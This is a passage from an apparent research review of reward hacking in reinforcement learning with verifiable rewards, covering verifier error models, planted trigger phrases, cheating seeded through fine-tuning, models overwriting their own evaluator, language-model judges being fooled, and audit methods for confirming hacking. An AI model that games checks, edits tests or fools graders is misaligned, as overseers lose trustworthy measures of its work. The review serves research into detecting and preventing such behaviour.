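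| Exploitable false positive | Judge accepts any response with a certain phrase | Write the phrase without solving the problem | Plateau, decline or collapse |

A wrong reference answer causes both kinds of error on the same problem, because the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhu and Kang that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean labels when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were wrong. These labels also pushed pass@k below the base model's for every k above 1, so they harmed more than reliability.

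### The signal factor J

For random errors, a short calculation shows how much of the learning signal survives. With false-positive rate ρ⁺ and false-negative rate ρ⁻, a correct response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If the model solves the problem with probability a, the mean reward that GRPO subtracts is about ρ⁺ + J·a in a large group. This leaves

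correct response: (1 − ρ⁻) − (ρ⁺ + J·a) = J(1 − a)

wrong response: ρ⁺ − (ρ⁺ + J·a) = −J·a

An exact verifier would give correct responses 1 − a and wrong responses −a, so random errors multiply both values by J. If J is above zero, training still favours correct responses but is slower. If J is zero, correct and wrong responses earn the same on average, and accuracy drifts in no consistent direction. If J is below zero, wrong responses earn more and accuracy collapses. Gupta and Joshi credit this analysis to Rad and colleagues, whose code-generation experiments agreed with it.

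Models can learn from very noisy rewards when J is positive. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which gave J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% of questions flipped, J was zero and the model learned nothing.

J alone doesn't determine the final accuracy. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and false positives raise that deviation most on hard problems. With both error rates at 0.2, J is 0.6, but the signal is 0.59 times its clean value on a problem with a success rate of 0.4 and only 0.31 times on one with a success rate of 0.05. With a KL penalty, the loss can also persist however long training runs, because the idealised solution multiplies the odds of success by e^(J/λ) instead of e^(1/λ). With λ = 1/3 and J = 0.6, a success rate of 0.5 becomes 0.86 instead of 0.95.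 The model matters too, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the reward on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

### Why J fails for errors the model can trigger

The calculation treats ρ⁺ as fixed, but training can raise it. Suppose the verifier accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, and 2% of the base model's wrong responses contain it. J is then 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. A response with the phrase always earns 1, compared with the model's accuracy, say 0.2 on average, for a response without it, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every response contains the phrase, the verifier accepts every response, right or wrong, so ρ⁺ is 1 and J is zero.

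*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested this by planting errors in a verifier for decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for up to 500 steps, with four rollouts for each of 64 new questions per step. An exact checker scored the same rollouts without affecting training. After training, each model answered 500 new questions 16 times each. The table gives the results in percent.

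| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B pass@16 | OLMo3-7B pass@1 | OLMo3-7B pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
| None | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 92.8 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
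| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

The two keywords had such different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. Qwen opened with "Certainly" and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Nearly every response earned the reward, so training had little signal left to improve the arithmetic. With "python", the model wrote code it could not run and then made up the result.

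The "Certainly" error in Qwen lowered pass@1 by 21 points compared with exact rewards but lowered pass@16 by only one point, so pass@16 would barely have revealed it. Pass@1 still improved over the base model, but that gain may partly come from less varied sampling, since lowering the base model's temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised its pass@1 to 53.3% without any training.

Random false negatives hurt OLMo more than random false positives at the same J of 0.5. Rad and colleagues found the opposite in their code experiments. At J = 0.3, their model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for exact rewards. So neither type is always worse when errors are random. The difference is clearer for systematic errors, because a model can avoid many false negatives and still solve the problem, but it can exploit a false positive to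 earn reward without solving it.

An extreme false-negative test supports this. The verifier rejected every response in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers and J was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat words, which confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. But if a verifier rejects every answer in one subject, the model gets no signal there and can't recover by changing its format.

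### Which triggers cause collapse

To predict a trigger's effect, the study defines its conditional advantage as the average advantage of responses containing the trigger, calculated with the exact verifier's rewards. It is positive if those responses are right more often than other responses to the same questions. The researchers trained OLMo once with each of about 60 three-word trigger phrases, and four of the phrases show the pattern.

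| Trigger phrase | Share of base responses | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common before training, so their initial error rates did little to predict how differently the runs would end. "To the result" appears in ordinary worked solutions, and the model kept solving many of the problems. "Reason step by" came from the instructions, which the model learned to repeat without giving an answer. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse responses, but it was rarer, and training on correct answers made it rarer still before the model could exploit it.

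To be exploited, a trigger also has to earn more reward than solving the problem. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it and trained almost normally. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy first fell and then began to recover after about step 100. The models probably ignored the 50% trigger because a wrong response containing it earns 0.5 on average, and a model that learns the arithmetic soon earns more by answering correctly. Correct answers can't earn more than a trigger that is always rewarded. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that can't explain it, because conditional advantage uses the exact verifier's rewards and doesn't depend on how often the trigger is rewarded.

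A verifier that makes fewer errors can produce a worse model. One verifier accepted wrong answers only on one side of the true value, while another accepted equally distant answers on both sides. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it led to lower accuracy, probably because its errors pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But they come from planted errors on one arithmetic task, where each trigger was simple and usually worked every time, while the errors in natural verifiers are less regular.

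### How reward and accuracy separate during a run

The errors above can lead to several different courses of training. Only some of them involve a fall in accuracy.

| Course | Training reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Rises late | Rises late but ends near the exact-verifier result |
| Plateau | Keeps rising or reaches its maximum | Rises, then stops short of that result |
| Divergence | Keeps rising | Declines |
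| Collapse | High | Falls close to zero |
| Rebound | Rises once later hacking attempts succeed | Falls after early attempts had failed and stopped |

The verifier that rejected English produced a delay. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a plateau on the benchmark from Gupta and Joshi's survey that lets models list labels instead of finding a rule. A valid rule might be "a train goes east if it has a red car", but the checker also accepted a list of the eastbound trains. A stricter checker renamed the trains before testing the answer, so a rule about red cars still worked but a list of names didn't.

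Two copies of OLMo-3-7B were trained for about 500 steps, one with a weaker checker and one with a stricter checker. In the run with the weaker checker, the training reward and the stricter checker's score rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. In the run with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. The comparison isolates the checker's effect well, but it includes only one run with each checker.

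Collapse is most obvious when a language model acts as the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues in which more than 94% of the model's outputs became the same generic phrase for introducing reasoning. Li and colleagues used a different judge, and 5 of their 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly settling on empty outputs within about 170 steps. The other five runs, with the same judge, did not collapse, so one healthy run does not show that a judge is safe to train against.

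A run can look healthy too early because a decline in hacking partway through training can be temporary. Gupta and Joshi report that in Wu and Tang's experiments, models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. The models' early attempts failed and they returned to honest solutions, but later attempts succeeded. Phi-4-mini ended with a hack rate of 99.9% and a pass@1 of 1.2%.

### Hacking seeded by fine-tuning data

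*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a collapse that began before RLVR. Each model received an arithmetic puzzle and two files, one for its solution and one containing the test. It could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by changing the files so that the test passed. A separate calculation checked whether the solution was correct. When the researchers applied RLVR directly to eight models, two learned to cheat.

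They then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All these solutions passed the test, but about 1.2% of them (fewer than 200) did so by cheating. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at the start of RLVR. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B later cheated in 80–90% of responses at their peak, and they became worse at solving the puzzle. In a final test with greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96.3% of the time. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the same model hardly cheated during RLVR, and its true reward reached about 0.78.

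The same fine-tuning had less effect on other models. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%. In a separate experiment with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% when just 5% of the examples were cheating solutions. That was 100 cheating examples, fewer than in the larger dataset, so the proportion may matter more than the number. The smaller dataset also had fewer honest examples, which could explain part of the difference.

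The learned behaviour carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a language-model monitor flagged 3% of Qwen3-8B's passing solutions as cheating after fine-tuning and 17% after RLVR on the puzzles. The models wrote answers that fitted only the visible tests, a different form of cheating from altering the test file. This suggests that training strengthened a more general tendency to pass tests by any available means, although the monitor's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

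### Scoring every rollout with an exact checker

Natural tasks rarely allow an exact score for every rollout. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that does. A set of rules allows or blocks a software request described by ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. The model explains each decision by citing the features responsible. A program can calculate every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision, so it can score the explanation exactly for both missing and unnecessary features.

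The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against different faulty verifiers, while the exact checker also scored every rollout. All runs started with a true score of 0.731. The table shows the first run for each verifier. The verifier's own score comes from small checks during training, and the true score from 96 held-out cases.

| Training verifier | Verifier's own final score | True final score | Steps without signal |
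|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.838 | 11 of 150 |
| Ignores unnecessary features | 1.00 | 0.667 | 68 of 150 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 1.00 | 0.714 | 137 of 150 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.46 | 0.641 | 0 of 150 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.62 | 0.875 | 16 of 150 |
| Language-model judge | 1.00 | 0.865 | 26 of 150 |

Reward and accuracy clearly diverged with the verifier that ignored unnecessary features. The model learned to cite almost every feature, and the average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5. In one late explanation, it cited eight features where three were enough. Its citations always included the necessary features, so the verifier gave it nearly full marks while the true score fell.

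The noisy verifier did about as much damage, but its score ended well below the true score, so the problem was visible in the reward. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores responses above their true value on average and pessimistic if it scores them below. High reward can hide a loss of quality only when the verifier overrates what the model has learned to write. The verifier with a missing rule was pessimistic, but it did no visible harm because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

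Ranking matters because GRPO compares responses within a group. The researchers therefore measured selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two responses, with ties counting half. It was 0.504, about chance, for the verifier that checked only the decision, and 0.208 for the one that ignored unnecessary features. Across their original runs, the loss in true score was roughly proportional to selection error multiplied by the share of steps with a learning signal. For the same product, optimistic verifiers caused about 2.3 times as much loss.

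That formula did not give reliable numbers elsewhere. When the team repeated the experiment with different software and models, the verifier that ignored unnecessary features reduced the true score in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the losses were between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Selection error and the direction of the bias can therefore help identify a risky verifier before training, but they can't predict the size of the loss.

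### Inherited or amplified hacking

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR only inherits hacking from the base model or amplifies it, partly because they measure different things. The idealised solution multiplies the probability of every accepted response, right or wrong, by the same factor. Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time and gives a wrong answer that passes 2% of the time. If training moves all probability to accepted responses, the trained model will solve the problem 83% of the time and hack 17%. Hacking is then about eight times as common among all responses, but its share of accepted responses is still one in six.

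Accuracy also rises in this example, so the idealised solution can't explain a fall in accuracy on the problem. For that, wrong responses have to become a larger share of the accepted ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives the exact condition for a verifier that accepts every correct response. If p is the share of responses the verifier accepts and q is the share of those that are wrong, accuracy is p(1 − q). It falls while reward rises when

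p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

For example, if p rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.40, reward rises by 0.20 but accuracy drops from 0.54 to 0.48. Hacked responses contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to q, so their share can grow faster as it increases. Other effects of the update can counteract this feedback, so it doesn't guarantee a collapse.

Shared parameters also change the proportion of hacked responses. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every answer's probability at each step. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one planted wrong answer for each problem. They kept the number of errors constant and varied how many problems had the same planted answer.

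Suppose the model tends to answer 13 on many problems. Training makes that answer more likely on problems where the verifier accepts it, and less likely on problems where the verifier rejects it, because the answer then scores below the group's average. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one affects its answers to the others. If the verifier wrongly accepts 13 on only one problem, updates from the rest therefore push the probability of that answer back down, but if it accepts 13 on every problem, all the updates raise it.

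Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability on answers the verifier accepted for an average problem. When each planted error applied to only one problem, this share fell to 2.5% after training, and true accuracy was 97.4%. When the same error applied to all 64 problems, the share rose to 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84.0%. The number of problems sharing an error made almost no difference when each problem had separate parameters.

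Hacking was higher for widely shared errors than for less widely shared ones at every learning rate where training remained stable, but whether it rose above the base model's level depended on the learning rate. The 16.0% average came from ten runs that varied widely, with a median of about 11%. With a learning rate three times as high, the hacked share rose by 60 percentage points when all problems shared the error. The researchers also report that two verifier repairs that removed the same number of errors produced accuracies up to 38 points apart, so a repair should start with mistakes the model already repeats across many problems. Experiments on a model with about 100,000 parameters can establish this mechanism, but they can't show how strong the effect is in a large language model.

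### When RLVR tolerates verifier errors

The strongest evidence that training can tolerate verifier errors comes from random errors. Besides Lv and colleagues' result, Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping rewards for up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run. Flipping 10% of individual rewards led to a drop of 3.0 to 4.7 points, so random noise can still do harm. Natural errors can also stay stable, as Zhang found with weak programming tests. The evidence that training amplifies errors comes mainly from errors that models could learn to trigger. The two sets of results are compatible once we account for four conditions.

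A model can learn to exploit a verifier error only if it produces responses that trigger the error. In the arithmetic experiments, rewarding responses that contained "python" ruined the base models but had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, because it never wrote the word during training. Rewards for responses of a particular length were also hard to exploit, and they only delayed most of those runs.

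Earlier training affects how readily a model finds and repeats a hack. This is why a small share of cheating examples changed the Qwen models so much but hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B. Testing a verifier with one model family therefore can't show that it is safe to use with another.

The incentive to hack the verifier grows when honest attempts rarely succeed. Across all the models Helff and colleagues tested, 40 shortcut answers came from the ten easier levels and 458 came from the ten harder ones. Wu and Tang also found rebounds most often when legitimate reward was scarce. The hard problems that leave the most room for new ability therefore also give the model the strongest incentive to hack.

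**Length of training.** A short run can end before the model learns to exploit the verifier's error. Helff and colleagues' training run would have looked sound if it had ended at step 200. In 1,000 tasks, they found no shortcuts with OLMo-3-32B but 13 with OLMo-3.1-32B, which had received more RLVR.

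## Confirming reward hacking on the model's own outputs

To confirm that a model hacked its verifier, an evaluator has to find wrong responses that the verifier accepted. To confirm that the model learned to do this, the evaluator also has to show that training made those responses more common. The reward curve isn't enough evidence for either, because a wrong response that passes earns the same reward as a correct one.

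### Why the training log can't settle the question

*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, from September 2026, proves its result about training records by comparing two hypothetical runs with the same base model, problems, verifier and random choices. In one run, every response the verifier accepts is correct, while in the other, some accepted responses are wrong. The optimiser receives only the verifier's labels, so both runs sample the same responses, make the same updates and produce the same log. An alarm calculated from the log therefore either goes off in both runs, which is a false alarm in the first, or goes off in neither and misses the hacking in the second.

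Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help identify them. The paper shows that for any accepted response and any method that uses only the log, there is a possible truth, consistent with the verifier's labels, under which the method mislabels that response at least half the time.

The proof assumes that the verifier never changes, that it accepts every correct response, and that the log contains no information about correctness beyond the verifier's labels. Allowing the verifier to reject some correct responses doesn't make hacking easier to confirm, since it only adds possibilities to tell apart. The assumption about outside information matters more, because the log includes the full text of every response, and a reader who can solve the problem will often see that an answer is wrong. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since the reader is using outside knowledge of the task.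 A sudden change in the log, such as most responses opening with the same phrase, is a good reason to check the responses but isn't proof of hacking.

The same paper gives an extreme example. Qwen2-0.5B had to rewrite a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final digits and wrong earlier ones, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test problems, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct. The researchers had made hacking likely by first fine-tuning the model on examples that included 30% hacks. The result shows that a verifier can accept far more responses than are correct, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

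### The checks in order

1. Re-grade stored rollouts with an independent grader.
2. Read a sample of the accepted responses.
3. Follow the false-positive share over training.
4. Sample the base model under the same verifier.
5. Retrain with a repaired verifier, if the cost allows.

Re-grading requires the text of the rollouts, so the training software has to save it along with the problem, step, reward and verifier version. The sample of rollouts to re-grade should cover the whole run and include rejected responses, because wrong answers the verifier accepted and correct answers it rejected can cancel in the average.

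An evaluator with a small budget can grade a larger share of the suspicious responses than of the others, but then has to weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose a run has 10,000 accepted responses, of which 1,000 look suspicious. The evaluator grades half of the suspicious ones and finds 200 wrong, then grades 5% of the others and finds 9 wrong. The estimated number of wrong responses is 200/0.5 + 9/0.05 = 580, or 5.8% of accepted responses. Without the weights, the estimate would be 209 out of 950, or 22%.

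The grader makes mistakes too, so a person has to read some of the responses. The grader may have rejected a correct response that the verifier accepted, or both may have accepted a wrong one. The person reading them needs written rules for what counts as wrong and shouldn't know which checkpoint produced each response. Even if 100 randomly chosen accepted responses are all correct, the true share of wrong ones could still be about 3%.

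The false-positive share is the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong. A rising share suggests that the model is learning to exploit the verifier, but the evaluator should also track false positives as a share of all rollouts. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of rollouts early in training and 70% later. If 15% of the accepted rollouts are wrong both times, the false-positive share stays flat, but false positives rise from 7.5% to 10.5% of all rollouts. The evaluator should also test every checkpoint on the same problems, because some problems have much weaker checks than others.

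Sampling the base model shows which wrong responses the verifier would have accepted before training. The comparison should use accepted responses from both models, sampled on the same problems with the same prompt and sampling settings. The base model may already produce a hack too rarely for it to appear in a small sample, so its absence there doesn't show that training introduced it.

Retraining with a stricter grader shows how much the verifier's errors hurt the model. The second run should use the same base model, problems, seeds and number of steps, so that only the reward differs. If the stricter grader is too expensive to run on every rollout, it can check some of them. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies which accepted rollouts to check and what reward to give a hack once the grader catches it. Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight hack the verifier and get a reward of 1, while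 the rest fail and get 0. If the grader changes the two rewards to 0, all eight are equal and the group gives no learning signal. A reward of −1 instead gives the hacks negative advantages, so the update makes them less likely.

Checking only some of the accepted responses can be enough. In the digit experiment, a correction based on a grader's audits brought accuracy to 97.2% when the grader checked all accepted responses and 95.2% when it checked a quarter of them. But a grader that influences training is no longer independent, so the held-out evaluation then needs a different grader.

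The results of the five checks fit together as follows.

| Evidence | Existing errors that training did not amplify | Learned exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive share early in training | Already near its later level | Below its later level |
| Trend in the share | Flat or falling | Rising |
| Base model's accepted responses | Contain the same errors about as often | Rarely contain them |
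| Wrong responses late in training | Varied | Often use the same trick |
| Retraining with a repaired verifier | Little change in held-out accuracy | Usually higher held-out accuracy |

### A full example with weak programming tests

Zhang's July 2026 study of leaky tests includes all five checks. Zhang preregistered the main questions, fixing the analysis and the criteria for success before collecting the data. In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct in five pairs of runs, with each run lasting 400 steps on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. The two runs in each pair differed only in whether the reward came from the original tests or the much larger set of extra tests.

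The held-out set had 292 tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. Both models were graded with the extra tests, but one model had trained on those tests, so they were not an independent grader for it. Any resulting bias should favour that model, which makes a small gap between the two more convincing.

The original tests inflated training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher on the held-out tasks, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75. This upper bound was below the preregistered margin of 1.5 points, so the study met its criterion for a small effect. However, training improved scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be between a quarter and a half of those gains.

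False positives account for nearly all of the extra reward. In the run with the original tests, 8.8% of all rollouts earned the reward but failed the extra tests, while 49.97% passed both sets. In the other run, 50.42% passed the extra tests.

Zhang also predicted where the false positives would occur. Before training, the base model wrote 16 programs for each task. Zhang measured a task's leakiness by taking the programs that passed its original tests and calculating the share that failed the extra ones. Leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false-positive share during training, and 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. On the 77 tasks that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

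The audit was better at ranking tasks than at confirming that they had no false positives. Training rollouts later exposed false positives in 74 tasks that had looked clean. Among these tasks, the audit had checked a median of 14 passing programs per task, too few to catch rarer errors. An audit doesn't need a model if a program can construct both right and wrong responses. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested their faulty verifiers on generated explanations with known errors.

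Zhang confirmed 47.57% of the false positives as wrong, but this share depended on the rules for judging them. It was 68.84% under the first set of rules and 59.91% under a later one, and it fell as Zhang identified more faults in the extra tests. One person made the final rulings, so someone else might reach a somewhat different number. At 47.57%, confirmed wrong programs earned about 4.2 points of reward.

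Zhang repeated the whole design with two other models.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false-positive share on leaky tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives confirmed as wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Trend in false-positive share | Flat | Slight decline | Flat |

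The Llama figure for confirmed errors is the least reliable because Zhang audited that model less thoroughly, and some of its failures were code with invalid syntax.

### Why this is inflation without detected exploitation

Because the tests were weak, the model could learn from wrong programs. In 11.9% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so the positive update reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests. Yet the false-positive share was near its long-run level within the first few steps and did not grow measurably.

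The base-model control supports the same conclusion. Zhang took 11 recurring errors and sampled the three models before training on the tasks where those errors had occurred. Among samples that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common before training as after for 9 of the 11 errors, averaged across models. Combining the models a different way gives 7 of 11. For the largest recurring error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model was not repeating a single incorrect program that passed the original tests.

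Zhang therefore concludes that the tests rewarded errors the models already made, and that training did not teach them to exploit the tests. The evidence supports this for the runs Zhang measured, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models also showed no growth in groups whose accepted programs were all false positives, but the statistical test for Llama would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time.

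The kind of error may explain why exploitation did not develop. Exploiting a missing edge case in one task's tests seldom helps with another task. Li and colleagues found that updates from other problems suppress an isolated error, while an error that works on many problems is much more likely to survive or grow. Exploitation could therefore develop if the tests accept the same trick on every task, such as a special value that passes every comparison.

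The study covers only small models and short tasks, so it doesn't show that weak tests are safe for a larger model that can recognise the tests or edit files. It also doesn't establish whether performance fell on particular tasks. On 47 held-out tasks with leaky original tests, the Qwen model trained on the original tests scored 1.60 points lower than its counterpart. Five tasks accounted for 60% of that gap, and the DeepSeek model trained on the original tests scored 1.39 points higher than its counterpart.

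### A weak judge whose errors became more important

Training with a language model as verifier gave a different result. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met.

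Three stronger models from different companies then re-graded responses to 300 test questions in each subject. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and counted a credit as wrong only if all three stronger models rejected it.

| Training judge | Agreement with stronger models | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
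|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76–83% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even when the number of wrong credits doesn't. If 390 of 1,000 new credits are wrong early in training and 390 of 600 are wrong later, the share rises from 39% to 65% only because real improvements have become rarer. Evaluators should therefore report the counts as well. In this case, other evidence also shows that the weak judge was a poor guide. Its reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

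The judges made three main kinds of mistake. They credited an answer that met only part of a criterion (36% of wrong credits), treated an implied point as stated (35%), or accepted a related but different claim (29%). These proportions barely changed during training, so the model seems to have found more cases of the same weaknesses.

Re-grading with the same rubric can't detect a problem with the rubric. Even after training with the stronger judge, models that graded without the rubric preferred the base model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. An independent grader should therefore assess how well the answers do the intended task, not just apply the training criteria more carefully.

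### Output checks, judges and internal probes

An output check is a program that examines the response, for example by running more tests or searching for a known trick. It uses little enough compute to run on every rollout and is easy to repeat, but it misses hacks that its author did not anticipate. A language-model judge can find errors that are hard to express as a rule. An internal probe is a small classifier that predicts hacking from the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while writing a response.

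In an exploratory part of the study, Zhang tested whether judges could tell false positives from correct programs without running the code. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen false positive as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct program. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Judge | Programs judged | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Trained small models' | 0.96 |
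| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Trained small models' | 0.89–0.90 |
| Code length alone | Trained small models' | 0.63–0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Its own | 0.62 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | Its own | 0.64 |

GPT-5.6 had previously reviewed the study's code, which may have helped it, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro had not. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro judged each other's programs, they did about as badly as on their own programs. This suggests that stronger models' errors are harder to detect, and it gives no evidence that judges favour their own work. The test covers only two models and one benchmark, but it is a reason not to validate a judge on a small model's mistakes and then use it on a large model's.

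A probe needs labelled examples of hacking, so errors in the labels affect the probe. If the hack is visible in the output, as when a model copies a value from the prompt, a simple string comparison can detect it without a probe. The probability a model assigns to its own response is an internal signal that is easier to obtain than a probe's, but in Zhang's tests it barely separated false positives from correct programs, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.54.

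Probes could be more useful when hacking no longer appears in the outputs. Zhang cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which the hack rate fell to 3% while internal signs of the ability to hack remained. Probe results also need the base-model control, because the average score can rise even if training only makes an existing behaviour more frequent.

Mahmoud and colleagues used another internal measure to decide when to stop training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and calculated how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. A smaller difference means that the model gives similar answers without the rubric. Within each of the four runs, this measure correlated with the stronger models' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. This is consistent with the theorem about training logs, which rules out a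 signal guaranteed to work on every task but allows one that works on some. The measure doesn't identify which responses are hacks.

### When the grader is also fooled

A stricter grader can have its own weaknesses. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that use simulated smartphone apps. Its verifier compares an agent's actions with a reference solution and uses a language model to judge free text, such as message content. An agent trained with an early version of this verifier as its reward learned to send messages full of nested template code, which the judge accepted even though they contained no meaningful answer. Adding a check on message style stopped this hack.

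The team then tested the repaired verifier on 450 hand-labelled attempts. Of the attempts it accepted, 99% were successes. When a language model judged whole attempts on its own, only 53% of those it accepted were successes, and the published scores imply that it accepted about a third of the failed attempts. The attempts came from various models running the benchmark, so the results don't show how the verifier would perform on a model trained for a long time to satisfy it. Graders therefore also need testing on responses from late checkpoints.

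Froger and colleagues also altered correct sequences of actions, sometimes in ways that should change the verdict and sometimes in ways that shouldn't, and checked whether the verifier responded correctly. This quickly finds expected weaknesses, but only hand-labelled responses can reveal unexpected ones. A grader from a different model family is less likely to share the training judge's errors, although all the judges in the rubric study made similar kinds of mistakes.

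If hand labels provide the grader's error rates, the evaluator can correct the false-positive share. Suppose the grader rejects a fraction s of wrong responses and a fraction f of correct ones. If it rejects a fraction r of the accepted rollouts, the estimated share that is truly wrong is

(r − f) / (s − f)

With r = 0.15, s = 0.90 and f = 0.08, the corrected estimate is 0.085, so slightly more than half of the apparent false positives are real. The correction is valid only if s and f come from responses like those in the run. If the model has learned to fool the grader as well, s will be lower than the value used and the estimate will be too small.

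### How to score cheating

After an evaluator identifies a hack, the result still depends on the scoring rule. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the estimate depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

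| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Remove from the data | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

R&D World reports that the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that removing the cheating attempts also removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

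The same choice affects pass@1 and pass@k. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 2% of attempts, cheats in 50% and fails in 48%.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 0.02 | 0.28 |
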